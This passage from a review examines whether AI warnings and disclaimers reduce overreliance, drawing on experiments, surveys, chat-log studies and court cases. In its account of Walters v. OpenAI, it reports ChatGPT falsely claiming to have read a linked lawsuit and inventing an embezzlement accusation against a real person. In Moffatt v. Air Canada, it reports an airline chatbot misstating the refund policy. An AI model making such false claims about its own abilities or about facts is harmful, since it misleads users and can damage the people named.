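weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advised number − first estimate).

Someone who first guesses 500, reads advice of 700 and settles on 650 has moved 150 of the 200 points toward the advice, a weight of 0.75. The table gives the acceptance rates for three cut-offs. Advice counts as helpful if following it would improve the answer.

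| Meaning of "accepted" | Helpful advice, control | Helpful advice, disclaimer | Unhelpful advice, control | Unhelpful advice, disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: switched to the suggested option | 66% | 71% | 56% | 44% |
| Jars: weight above 0.01 | 91% | 91% | 85% | 78% |
| Jars: weight above 0.5 | 80% | 74% | 61% | 53% |
| Jars: weight above 0.99 | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |

On the LSAT, people who saw the disclaimer accepted less bad advice and slightly more good advice. The ratio of the acceptance rate for good advice to the rate for bad advice, which would be 1 if people accepted both equally often, was 1.17 in the control group and 1.62 with the disclaimer (*p* = 0.04). The disclaimer was also the only condition in which people's confidence rose less after accepting bad advice than after accepting good advice.

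On the jars, the disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio at any cut-off. People who saw it were less likely to adopt a bad estimate outright (21% compared with 32%). They also adopted fewer good ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment also tested highlighting improbable words in red and removing the final answer from the advice so that participants had to work it out. On the LSAT, both measures reduced acceptance of bad advice more than the disclaimer did, to 38% and 37% respectively. But acceptance of good advice also fell, to 52% and 58%, and neither measure significantly improved the ratio. The one-sentence disclaimer therefore performed at least as well as these more elaborate measures, which took participants longer to read.

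The LSAT result is encouraging but uncertain. Its *p*-value of 0.04 would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three interventions, even before correcting for testing them on two tasks. The disclaimer group also did not answer significantly more questions correctly. Using equal amounts of good and bad advice makes any intervention that encourages caution look more useful than it would be if most advice were good. If nine in ten pieces of conflicting advice were right, the figures in the table imply that people would make the right decision about 64% of the time without the LSAT disclaimer and 70% with it. If the small rise in acceptance of good advice was due to chance, the second figure falls to 65%. With the same share of good advice in the jar task, the disclaimer would reduce right decisions from about 76% to 71% at the middle cut-off.

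### Whether readers can check the answer themselves

Users can't tell which advice is bad from a disclaimer that appears on all of it, yet the disclaimer appeared to help on the LSAT. It may have helped by prompting people to check the advice against the question, which they could do themselves. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad argument without outside knowledge.

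Participants could check less in the other tasks. They couldn't count the hidden beans in a photograph. Readers of the economics article would have needed to know the research on tax cuts, and Spearing and colleagues suggest that participants lacked the knowledge to find flaws in the argument. This might also explain why their passage about AI errors seemed to work better with a correction, which supplied some of that knowledge.

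Some evidence counts against this explanation. Of the three intervention groups, the one shown the disclaimer differed least from the control group in how long people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt, which doesn't suggest much extra scrutiny. Medical students can also check a diagnosis to some extent, yet the warning had no detectable effect on them. The explanation is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it would require putting the same warning on questions that differ only in how easily readers can check the answers.

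If this is right, general warnings will be least useful for many of the questions people ask about their health. The man with weak kidneys can read "Check important information" and believe it, but he can't find the error in a false reassurance about ibuprofen and lisinopril by reasoning about the answer. He has to check another source, and the notice doesn't identify one.

### What the review adds

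Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures for organisations to introduce, but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. Only three of the 18 studies in their table tested a general warning: the trial with medical students, the economics experiments and the LSAT experiment. The classroom study isn't among them. Two of the three had null results and one was a partial success, so "mixed" is fair, but three studies with different tasks, wordings and outcomes can't establish the size of the average effect.

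The table also indicates that researchers know little about the steps between a warning and a decision. It lists reliance as a focus of all 18 studies, verification of six and skepticism of only two. For the three studies of general warnings, it lists only reliance, although the economics experiments also measured general trust in AI text. If a warning fails, the usual design therefore can't show whether people didn't notice it, didn't believe it, checked the answer but missed the error, or found the error and used the answer anyway.

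The review describes research by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who planted plausible false claims in a language model's answers and recorded how 77 people used them in quizzes, summaries and travel plans. One habit that distinguished the people who overrelied most was accepting misinformation despite hesitating over it, so more doubt would not necessarily have helped them.

The review by Blanchard and colleagues describes the LSAT experiment as the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. This summary is harder to accept, because Bo and colleagues didn't measure awareness of possible errors, and on the LSAT the disclaimer changed behaviour without significantly lowering participants' ratings of the advice's accuracy. The economics experiments support the claim better, although in those the long passage about AI changed attitudes and the short warning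 did not.

### Proposed reasons for weak effects

General warnings may fail because they don't identify what is wrong. Someone who takes "ChatGPT can make mistakes" seriously still doesn't know which sentence to doubt. The correction in the economics experiment worked, which fits this explanation, because it identified the article as misleading. But it also supplied counterarguments and invoked fact-checkers, so the experiment doesn't establish that identifying the article made the difference. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, described in the previous section, the hedges were attached to particular answers, and the first-person ones improved accuracy even though they were placed at random.

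People may stop noticing a message they see constantly, which Bo and colleagues call alarm fatigue. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users, but they didn't test this, and their participants answered only four questions. The classroom study covered a single assignment, so it couldn't measure whether a warning's effect declines over months of use either.

Warnings may lose their effect as users become familiar with them. The two studies with null results used ChatGPT's own notice, which many participants had probably seen often, while the two with more favourable results used longer sentences that would have been new to them. In the LSAT experiment, just over half of the participants used chatbots at least weekly. But the studies also differed in their subjects, samples and tasks, any of which could explain the results. A better test would show both wordings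 to regular users over several weeks and measure whether the effect of each fades.

A general warning at the end of an answer doesn't change the answer's wording, so a confidently worded answer may influence users more than the warning does. In the trivia experiments described in the section on training, people treated an answer without hedges as a confident one and relied on it accordingly.

To test this account, researchers would have to vary the warning and the confidence of the wrong answer independently, which none of the experiments in this section did. The LSAT disclaimer followed the same direct recommendation that the control group saw, and the economics article was one-sided in every condition with a warning. The review's table lists studies of confidence wording separately from studies of general warnings.

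The missing experiment would present each wrong answer in confident and hedged wording, with and without the warning. Suppose the warning reduced acceptance from 60% to 50% for hedged answers but only from 80% to 78% for confident ones. That would be good evidence that confident wording makes a warning less effective. If acceptance fell by 10 points in both cases, the warning's effect would not depend on the wording, and a developer could expect some benefit from a warning even beside a confidently wrong answer. The experiment would also need right answers in the same four versions, because a warning that reduced acceptance of right and wrong answers equally would not have helped users tell them apart.

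The position of the warning may matter too. In the economics experiments, neither the short notice after the article nor the long passage before it significantly reduced agreement. A warning can therefore fail even when it comes first, but the two warnings also differed in length and content, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of position.

Admitting that it can be wrong could make a system seem honest and so increase trust in everything else it produces. Research on human speakers, covered in the section on neutrality statements, gives some support for this. Blanchard and colleagues cite related work in which people who thought about a persuader's tactics found the persuader more credible when the tactics seemed credible. They add that nobody has studied whether users see a chatbot's disclaimers as credible or manipulative.

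The experiments give no sign that warnings raise trust. ChatGPT's notice didn't significantly change trust in AI text, and the classroom disclaimers didn't significantly change students' trust in the tutor. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the disclaimer rated the advice as less helpful. Warnings might still raise trust in a system that proved right nearly every time, but none of these studies tested one.

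**Competing signals.** An organisation that posts a warning usually also promotes its product, and Blanchard and colleagues argue that calling a tool reliable or vetted can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is meant to raise. In the classroom comments, for example, several students trusted the tutor because their instructor approved of it, and one gave this as the main reason for using a tool that merely "seems ok". A hospital's logo above a chatbot might affect patients in the same way, but the review found little research on branded interfaces.

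### Small benefits at low cost

A warning can be worth having even if it helps few people, because it takes developers almost no effort to add and users only a moment to read. Bo and colleagues recommend disclaimers for these reasons, as a low-effort way to reduce overreliance.

The null results don't rule out a small benefit. With 100 people in each of two groups, roughly the size of the groups in the economics experiments, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but will usually miss one of 0.2. A warning that reduced the share of people who accept a wrong answer from 50% to 45% would stop 50,000 out of every million people who received one from accepting it, but an experiment would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

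That benefit must be weighed against any right answers that people reject because of the warning. When a system is right nine times in ten, a one-point fall in the acceptance of right answers affects as many people as a nine-point fall in the acceptance of wrong ones. But for medical answers, a warning that leads people to check could be worthwhile even if most of the checks were unnecessary, because a needless question to a pharmacist does far less harm than a false reassurance can. The warning would not be worthwhile if it led people to stop taking a prescribed drug.

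The low cost also means a company can add a warning and do nothing else. The warning would then be a poor substitute for the alternatives Blanchard and colleagues describe, such as grounding answers in verified documents or having a person review some answers before users see them.

### Warnings that name a weak spot

A fixed warning can still be informative if it describes where a system tends to fail. Blanchard and colleagues regard this approach as more promising than general warnings. Their main evidence is a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people descriptions of an AI system's behaviour, including its patterns of failure, in three kinds of task. According to the review, these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately.

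The 100-answer example from the first section suggests why this could work. Suppose the 25 answers with the selective caveat were the ones about drug interactions. A standing notice that "this assistant is often wrong about drug interactions" would apply to the same 25 answers, so it would have the same advantage over a general warning.

This depends on the developer knowing where the errors are and updating the notice as the model changes. Users also have to recognise that the warning applies to them. A man who asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back may think his question is about back pain, not a drug interaction. He would see that a notice about medicine as a whole applied to him, but it would mark every medical answer and so couldn't help him tell the right ones from the wrong ones. There is also no good evidence that people examine an answer more closely because of its subject,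 since none of the studies in the review compared a risky subject with a safer one.

Software can flag individual answers so that users don't have to recognise the problems themselves. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each exchange with a chatbot to a second language model, by default one from a different company. The second model looks for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence, possibly invented facts and reliance on the chatbot for medical or legal judgement. A small label below the answer shows whether the second model found any. Clicking the label opens an explanation, and the extension can highlight the passage concerned.

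In a two-week field study, 45 frequent chatbot users tried the extension in their everyday conversations. Nearly all said they had become more aware of AI's potential harms, and one wrote that "chatbots may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". But Elangovan and colleagues found that this awareness didn't necessarily lead to discernible changes in behaviour. Even warnings about particular passages may raise doubt without changing what people do, although a study of 45 people could easily miss a modest change.

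A "possible invention" flag is about whether a claim is true, but a flag for medical reliance depends on how someone is using the answer, so it can appear beside accurate advice. Users who see the medical flag on many accurate answers may start to ignore both flags.

The label also appears when the second model finds no problem, which creates a risk that a general notice doesn't have. If the chatbot wrongly reassures the man with weak kidneys and the second model makes the same mistake, he would see a label indicating that no issues were detected. He might reasonably take that as a second opinion and have less reason to ask a pharmacist than if he had seen no label.

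## Surveys and records of real conversations

Experiments measure how people react to caveats that researchers show them. To learn about ordinary use, researchers have asked people what they would do after reading a medical answer and studied what users typed after getting answers in real conversations.

### Fifteen medical answers and 115 readers

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Each participant read 15 short chatbot answers, three for each of five health problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. An AI tool wrote the answers, and the researchers classed ten as accurate and five as inaccurate. Participants rated on seven-point scales whether each answer was accurate, whether it sounded confident, and whether they would follow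 it or seek a second opinion.

Trust was about two points lower for inaccurate answers than for accurate ones. Age, health literacy and experience with medical chatbots had no detectable association with trust. It is unclear exactly what the trust score measured, because none of the rating statements that Denecke and Gabarron describe is directly about trust. But willingness to follow the advice differed by a similar amount, averaging 5.1 for accurate answers and 3.1 for inaccurate ones.

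Participants still missed errors. One answer that the researchers labeled inaccurate attributed the headache to "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water. Only 41.7% of participants judged it inaccurate, and 35.7% judged it accurate. No clinician checked the researchers' labels, and a hedged reassurance like this one is hard to call false, because eye strain could be the most likely cause even though the advice could be dangerous for someone having a stroke.

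The researchers also classed the answers as confident or tentative in tone, but participants rated both kinds as sounding almost equally confident. The table gives average ratings, calculated from the published figures for each answer.

| "The chatbot sounds confident" (out of 7) | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate answers | 4.0 | 4.1 |

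Participants seem to have given high confidence ratings to answers they found convincing, whatever the wording. This doesn't show that hedges have no effect, because Denecke and Gabarron didn't test whether the tentative answers sounded more tentative, and hedges clearly changed reliance in the trivia experiments. In optional comments, some participants wrote that words such as "probably" and "maybe" lowered their confidence in the advice. Two small language models sorted those comments into themes, and no person checked the results.

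### The heartburn answer

One of the inaccurate answers told the user to ignore heartburn because it is "never dangerous", then added that the advice was "not a substitute for a professional medical opinion". The disclaimer limits the authority of the advice but doesn't retract the word "never", even though nobody would need a professional opinion about heartburn if it were never dangerous.

Participants rated their willingness to follow this answer at 2.44 out of 7, the lowest rating of the 15 answers, and 88.7% said they would seek a second opinion. Comparison with the other inaccurate answers, which had no disclaimer, suggests that the disclaimer wasn't the reason for their caution.

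| Inaccurate answer | Disclaimer | Judged it inaccurate | Judged it accurate | Would seek a second opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | No | 41.7% | 27.0% | 87.8% |
| Rash | No | 58.3% | 21.7% | 87.8% or 88.7% |
| Headache | No | 41.7% | 35.7% | 73.9% |
| Heartburn | Yes | 76.5% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Child's fever | No | 71.3% | 17.4% | 40.9% |

(Denecke and Gabarron give two figures for the rash. Their figure for the fever also conflicts with their statement that, for answers without a disclaimer, at most 20.9% of participants were neutral about a second opinion and at most 15.7% disagreed. Those limits would leave at least 63.4% in agreement.)

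Although the chest pain answer had no disclaimer and far fewer people thought it was wrong, almost as many wanted a second opinion about it as about the heartburn answer. At least 46% of participants wanted a second opinion about chest pain even though they hadn't judged the answer inaccurate. People evidently want a doctor's view of a frightening symptom even without a disclaimer.

Across all 15 answers, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50.4% to 88.7% with a disclaimer and from 40.9% to 88.7% without one. The 50.4% figure was for an accurate answer about a rash. If the rash was harmless, fewer second opinions would be sensible and wouldn't mean the disclaimer had failed.

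Comparing the two groups of answers can't isolate the effect of disclaimers, because the groups also differed in accuracy. Six of the seven answers with a disclaimer were accurate, compared with four of the eight without one. Suppose that, without a disclaimer, 60% of people would seek a second opinion after an accurate answer and 90% after an inaccurate one, and that a disclaimer raises both figures by five percentage points. The average share of people seeking a second opinion would then be about 69% for the answers with disclaimers and 75% for those without, so disclaimers would appear to discourage second opinions even though they raised the rate for both accurate and inaccurate answers.

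Another problem is that the survey contained no inaccurate answer with both a tentative tone and a disclaimer. The only inaccurate answer with a disclaimer was the one about heartburn, and the researchers had classed its tone as confident.

All participants also saw the answers in the same order. If the published numbering follows that order, each inaccurate answer came between two accurate ones about the same problem. Participants would have read an accurate heartburn answer just before the inaccurate one and could have noticed the difference. They would also have seen three inaccurate answers by then, which may have made them more suspicious. The last two inaccurate answers, about heartburn and the child's fever, were the two that most people recognised as wrong. A person who asks a real chatbot about heartburn usually gets only one answer and has nothing to compare it with.

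The disclaimers also varied in wording. Some said the chatbot was an AI and couldn't diagnose, while others asked the user to consult a healthcare provider, so the survey combined role disclaimers with referrals. One accurate answer about chest pain told the user to call the emergency services and added that the advice didn't replace medical care. Going to hospital would both follow that advice and provide a second opinion.

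Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge these limits and call their results exploratory. A randomised comparison like those in the sections on experiments could isolate the effect of the heartburn disclaimer if it also included an accurate heartburn answer.

### Asking readers whether a disclaimer influenced them

In *The Transparency Trap*, an exploratory preprint by a secondary-school student, 52 people rated short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. For each paragraph, they also rated how much "the disclaimer" had influenced their opinion, even when there was no disclaimer. The average influence rating was 3.12 out of 5 without a disclaimer and between 3.23 and 3.40 with one, depending on its position and format. Because the ratings were nearly as high without a disclaimer, they can't measure the influence of a real one. Some participants may have been thinking of a disclaimer on an earlier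 screen, or may have chosen a middling number because the question made no sense.

The preprint also proposes a "transparency paradox", in which disclaimers make AI seem more honest and therefore more trustworthy. The evidence is a few written comments, including one from a participant who felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. The idea is plausible, but the preprint reports no comparison of trust with and without disclaimers that could support it.

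### What users typed next

Records of real conversations avoid the problem of self-reports because researchers can read what users did next, at least within the chat. Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from two public collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly; Biswas and Lin used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's models. According to *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), WildChat's creators gave people free access in exchange for permission to publish their chats.

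A language model screened each pair of answer and reply, keeping those in which the answer made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it. About three-quarters of the pairs (368,644) met both conditions. The model then labelled each of these replies as accepting, checking or challenging. A reply that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as challenging.

Users checked or challenged the answer, which Biswas and Lin call scrutiny, in 28.7% of qualifying replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). These figures are approximate because a model labeled the replies. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the sampled "checking" labels, 92% of the "challenging" labels and 81% of the "accepting" labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

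Scrutiny also varied widely between conversations. Among those with at least five qualifying replies, the tenth with the most scrutiny had rates of about 70% or more. Users who had just challenged an answer challenged the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% for users who had just accepted one. Most of this repetition came from differences between conversations, so a few conversations in which users repeatedly challenged answers account for much of the average.

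Biswas and Lin found hedges and disclaimers by searching the answers for set patterns of words. They compared users' replies, adjusting for the topic of the opening message, the length of the answer, the model and the stage of the conversation. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers with a hedge than after other answers, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. For disclaimers, these ratios were 47% and 67% higher.

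Suppose that in 100 replies to answers with neither kind of caveat, users accept the answer 71 times, check it 13 times and challenge it 16 times. These ratios then imply the following percentages.

| User's next message | No caveat | With a hedge | With a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 71% | 70% | 61% |
| Checks | 13% | 14% | 16% |
| Challenges | 16% | 16% | 23% |

Users therefore scrutinized answers with hedges barely more than answers without them. One reason may be that the method counts a hedge anywhere in an answer, even on a minor point. It found hedges in 62% of Grok's answers, and users have little reason to react to wording that appears in most answers. The search also made mistakes. The reviewer agreed with 72% of the flags in a sample of about 20 answers flagged for hedges.

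The association between disclaimers and challenging is stronger, but it doesn't show that disclaimers made users more careful. Models may add disclaimers to incomplete or evasive answers, which users may challenge for other reasons. A user who objects to the disclaimer itself, perhaps by insisting that the chatbot can answer the question, could also count as challenging. Refusals had an even stronger association with challenging, and because Biswas and Lin studied one feature at a time, the figure for disclaimers may partly reflect refusals in the same answers.

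The associations also depended on the topic. In technical help, hedges were associated with slightly more checking and about 14% less challenging, relative to accepting. Users with a faulty program may treat an uncertain answer as the start of a joint search for the problem, because they can run the suggested fix and report the result. In practical guidance, probably the closest of the seven topics to health advice, neither hedges nor disclaimers had a detectable association with scrutiny. Biswas and Lin didn't analyse medical conversations separately.

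Features of the answer generally predicted the user's next move poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from these features scored 0.55, and predictions from the topic, the type of request and the stage of the conversation scored 0.59. Whether a user asks "Are you sure?" seems to depend mostly on things neither set of measures captured.

The study had no answer key, so it can't show whether users scrutinised wrong answers more than right ones, or whether the scrutiny worked. A user who asks for confirmation is usually asking the same model that made the claim. The chat often gave users little else to check the claim against. About 32% of the answers in qualifying pairs seemed to invoke research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address.

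### What intentions and chat records leave out

Saying one would get a second opinion is easier than getting one, which takes time and often money. Reports of past behaviour are a little more reliable. KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in the United States and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who had used it for physical health, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had used it for mental health.

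These figures aren't directly comparable with the intentions in the survey by Denecke and Gabarron, and KFF didn't ask about caveats. Some people may have planned to see a doctor anyway, and those who went may not have asked about the chatbot's answer. But the poll identifies an obstacle that hypothetical questions miss. Among people who had used AI for health, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using it, and 18% (38% of those under 30) said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. A chatbot that refers these people to a doctor is recommending something they already had trouble doing. Among all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without following up with a provider, which is nearly six in ten of the users.

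Chat records have the opposite weakness, because they show what users actually do, but only inside the chat. Biswas and Lin could study an answer only if the user replied to it. If someone reads a false reassurance about ibuprofen and closes the window, there is no reply to label, and the record doesn't show whether they took the tablet or phoned a pharmacist. If they later return with an unrelated question, it wouldn't qualify as a reply to that answer.

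*Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, an analysis of Reddit posts, also describes users who compared chatbot answers with doctors' advice, web searches and other chatbots. One was still confused about the cause of the symptoms after consulting a chatbot, Google and a professional. Another already accepted the point of a role disclaimer, admitting "I know AI is not able to diagnose", but uploaded MRI scans to ChatGPT anyway.

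Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's model, from one week. Users checked facts less often, by 3.7 percentage points, when Claude produced something such as a document or a program. Anthropic cautions that users may have tested the results elsewhere or compared Claude's claims with what they already knew.

Neither collection used by Biswas and Lin represents chatbot users in general. WildChat has an unusually large share of heavy users, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). People who publish a conversation on ShareChat may choose one in which they caught the chatbot in a mistake, which would inflate the rate of challenges.

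Records of clicks capture some checking outside the conversation, but they can understate it because people can check an answer without using the links they are given. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), only 1% of visits to Google pages with an AI-written summary led to a click on one of the summary's sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, ChatGPT had the highest rate of clicks on references, at about 12%. For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), researchers used a browser extension to log every page that participants opened while answering questions with a chatbot's help. Excluding other AI tools, only 1% of those pages came from links that the chatbot had provided, so a count of clicks on its links would have missed nearly all visits to other websites.

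A similar extension could help show what caveats do in everyday use. Volunteers would ask a chatbot their own health questions and get answers with randomly varied caveats, while the extension logged the pages they opened. A few days later, researchers would ask whether they had spoken to a doctor or pharmacist and what they had decided. Clinicians would also have to judge the accuracy of each answer without seeing its caveats, so that the study could distinguish people who had caught an error from people who had double-checked good advice.

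## Product notices, laws and court rulings

A company sued over a false answer can cite its caveat in its defense without having to prove that warnings change what people do. It can argue that a warned reader had no good reason to take the answer as fact, and that the warning is evidence of reasonable care.

Users can also have a duty to check a model's answers. Blanchard and colleagues describe courts in several jurisdictions that sanctioned lawyers for submitting precedents that AI had invented. The courts treated this as a professional failure to check and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. A public database listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings by May 2026.

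### Walters v. OpenAI: a false accusation that the reader rejected

On May 3, 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun-rights news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl sat on the foundation's board. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that he pasted in. He then opened a new chat and gave it only a link.

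OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of what followed. ChatGPT replied, accurately, that it couldn't access the internet or read documents, and recommended a qualified legal professional. When Riehl sent the link again, ChatGPT contradicted this caveat, claiming to have reviewed the document and describing an embezzlement case against an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl asked once more whether it could read the link. ChatGPT again said it could, and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host who had never been the treasurer and had no part in the lawsuit.

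OpenAI had also warned Riehl when he signed up or logged in, and in terms of use that he accepted twice. A line below the text box read, "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists three grounds for the ruling.

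Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. She cited OpenAI's warnings, ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open the link, and its knowledge cutoff, which was before the lawsuit. Riehl had also admitted he knew the output was false.

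**Fault.** Walters had no evidence that OpenAI fell short of what a reasonable publisher would do. Cason counted "robust and recurrent warnings" as part of OpenAI's reasonable care, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false, and he couldn't.

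**Damages.** Walters conceded that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it.

It is unclear how much the warnings mattered to Riehl. He had the complaint, had read a press release about it and had known Walters for over a decade. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that he suspected at one point that ChatGPT was describing a different lawsuit against Walters, found in files that weren't public. He searched online, phoned the head of the foundation and established in about an hour and a half that the story was false. Someone asking about a stranger would have seen the same warnings but had much less information to check the answer against.

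OpenAI's expert testified in the company's defence that the chatbot's output contained "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags", according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that ordinary readers often don't treat contradictions as red flags.

In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Walters argued that the warnings proved OpenAI knew it was circulating falsehoods, and compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), Cason distinguished knowing that errors are possible from knowing that a specific output is probably false. The uniform warning therefore helped OpenAI,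 because it counted as notice to the reader about every answer but didn't show that the company knew this one was probably false.

Courts have also considered wording closer to a neutrality statement. Walters's lawyer cited *Harcrow v. Struhar*, a 1999 Georgia case in which the defendant had said "I'm not saying that" the plaintiffs were responsible for an atrocious act. The court held that this disclaimer alone didn't rule out a finding that the defendant had falsely accused them of a crime. Leges et Ratio's *The case Walters v OpenAI* (2023), a blog post, argues that the precedent didn't control Walters's case, partly because the quoted passage was about telling opinion from fact. OpenAI cited a federal case from Pennsylvania in which hedges such as "we do not know" and "we believe" removed a statement's defamatory meaning. The outcomes may differ because the Georgia defendant denied making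 a claim, while the hedges in the Pennsylvania case weakened the claim itself, but two cases don't establish a rule.

The ruling is a weak guide to future cases because it comes from a trial court and the claim failed on every ground. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, says it offers only limited insight for that reason, but adds that lawsuits of this kind are moot if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. A warning is a better defence when readers already expect mistakes, and Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, considers it an open question whether courts will give disclaimers the same weight as AI becomes more accurate and trusted.

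### Moffatt v. Air Canada: a false promise that the customer believed

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied within a week, but didn't get the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

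In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule through the link, because Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The airline also tried to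 rely on its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

Blanchard and colleagues cite the Air Canada case as a sign that disclosure gives companies only limited protection. The decision supports that only indirectly, because the tribunal doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot could be wrong. It also didn't decide whether a prominent notice, or a contract term if the airline had submitted one as evidence, would have changed the result.

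| | Walters v. OpenAI | Moffatt v. Air Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | The man whom the false statement described | The customer who asked the question |
| Main legal question | Could the reader reasonably take the statement as fact? | Did the customer reasonably rely on it? |
| What the user had been told | Repeated warnings of errors, and that ChatGPT couldn't open the link | A link to the correct policy |
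| What the user did | Checked the claim and didn't publish it | Bought two tickets |
| Loss | None claimed | C$650.88 |
| Result | OpenAI won | Air Canada paid |

The rulings answer different legal questions on different facts, so they don't conflict. Air Canada was also the authority on its own refund policy, so Moffatt had more reason to trust its chatbot than Riehl had to trust ChatGPT about a lawsuit it couldn't read.

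A man who damaged his kidneys after a chatbot falsely reassured him about ibuprofen would, like Moffatt, have relied on the answer and been harmed as a result. But he would also have seen warnings, as Riehl did. Neither ruling settles his case, which would involve physical injury and possibly other areas of law. His case would be closer to the Air Canada case if the chatbot belonged to his clinic and discussed the clinic's own advice.

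### Where companies put warnings

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), a legal paper written before the ruling, argues that a disclaimer should affect liability only if the legal claim depends on the user's reaction and the disclaimer causes the user to understand the output as untrue. On that view, a warning that nobody notices should have little effect on liability.

One of the paper's authors had used ChatGPT for months with a premium account without ever seeing the notice OpenAI showed to first-time users. The author saw only the line in small type at the bottom of each chat. In its brief, OpenAI calls its warnings "prominent" and relies on that same line. The company was also advertising "Instant Answers" in app stores, which encourages the opposite attitude to the warning.

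The notice Riehl saw warned of errors about people and facts, the kind he then encountered. The later notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", adds an instruction but no longer indicates what might be wrong. Neither version mentions health. In the experiments described earlier, the later notice had no detectable effect on medical students or on readers of a misleading article. If a court considers what a reasonable reader would understand from a warning, rather than what actual readers do, the notice could succeed as a legal defence without protecting users.

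Regulators can also act against unsupported advertising claims. Blanchard and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission obtained $193,000 from DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as equivalent to a human lawyer.

### Laws that require a notice

Several laws now require companies or health providers to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The laws apply to different products and require different wording.

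| Law | Applies since | Who must give the notice | What people must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 3030 | January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters | That AI generated the message, and how to contact a human |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Operators of companion chatbots | That they are not communicating with a human |
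| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | That the chatbot is AI, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | August 2026 | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | That they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious |

The laws also differ on timing. AB 3030 requires the notice at the start of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. New York requires a reminder at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours if the conversation continues. California's SB 243 requires a reminder and a suggestion to take a break every three hours for users the operator knows are minors. Article 50 requires the information no later than the first interaction.

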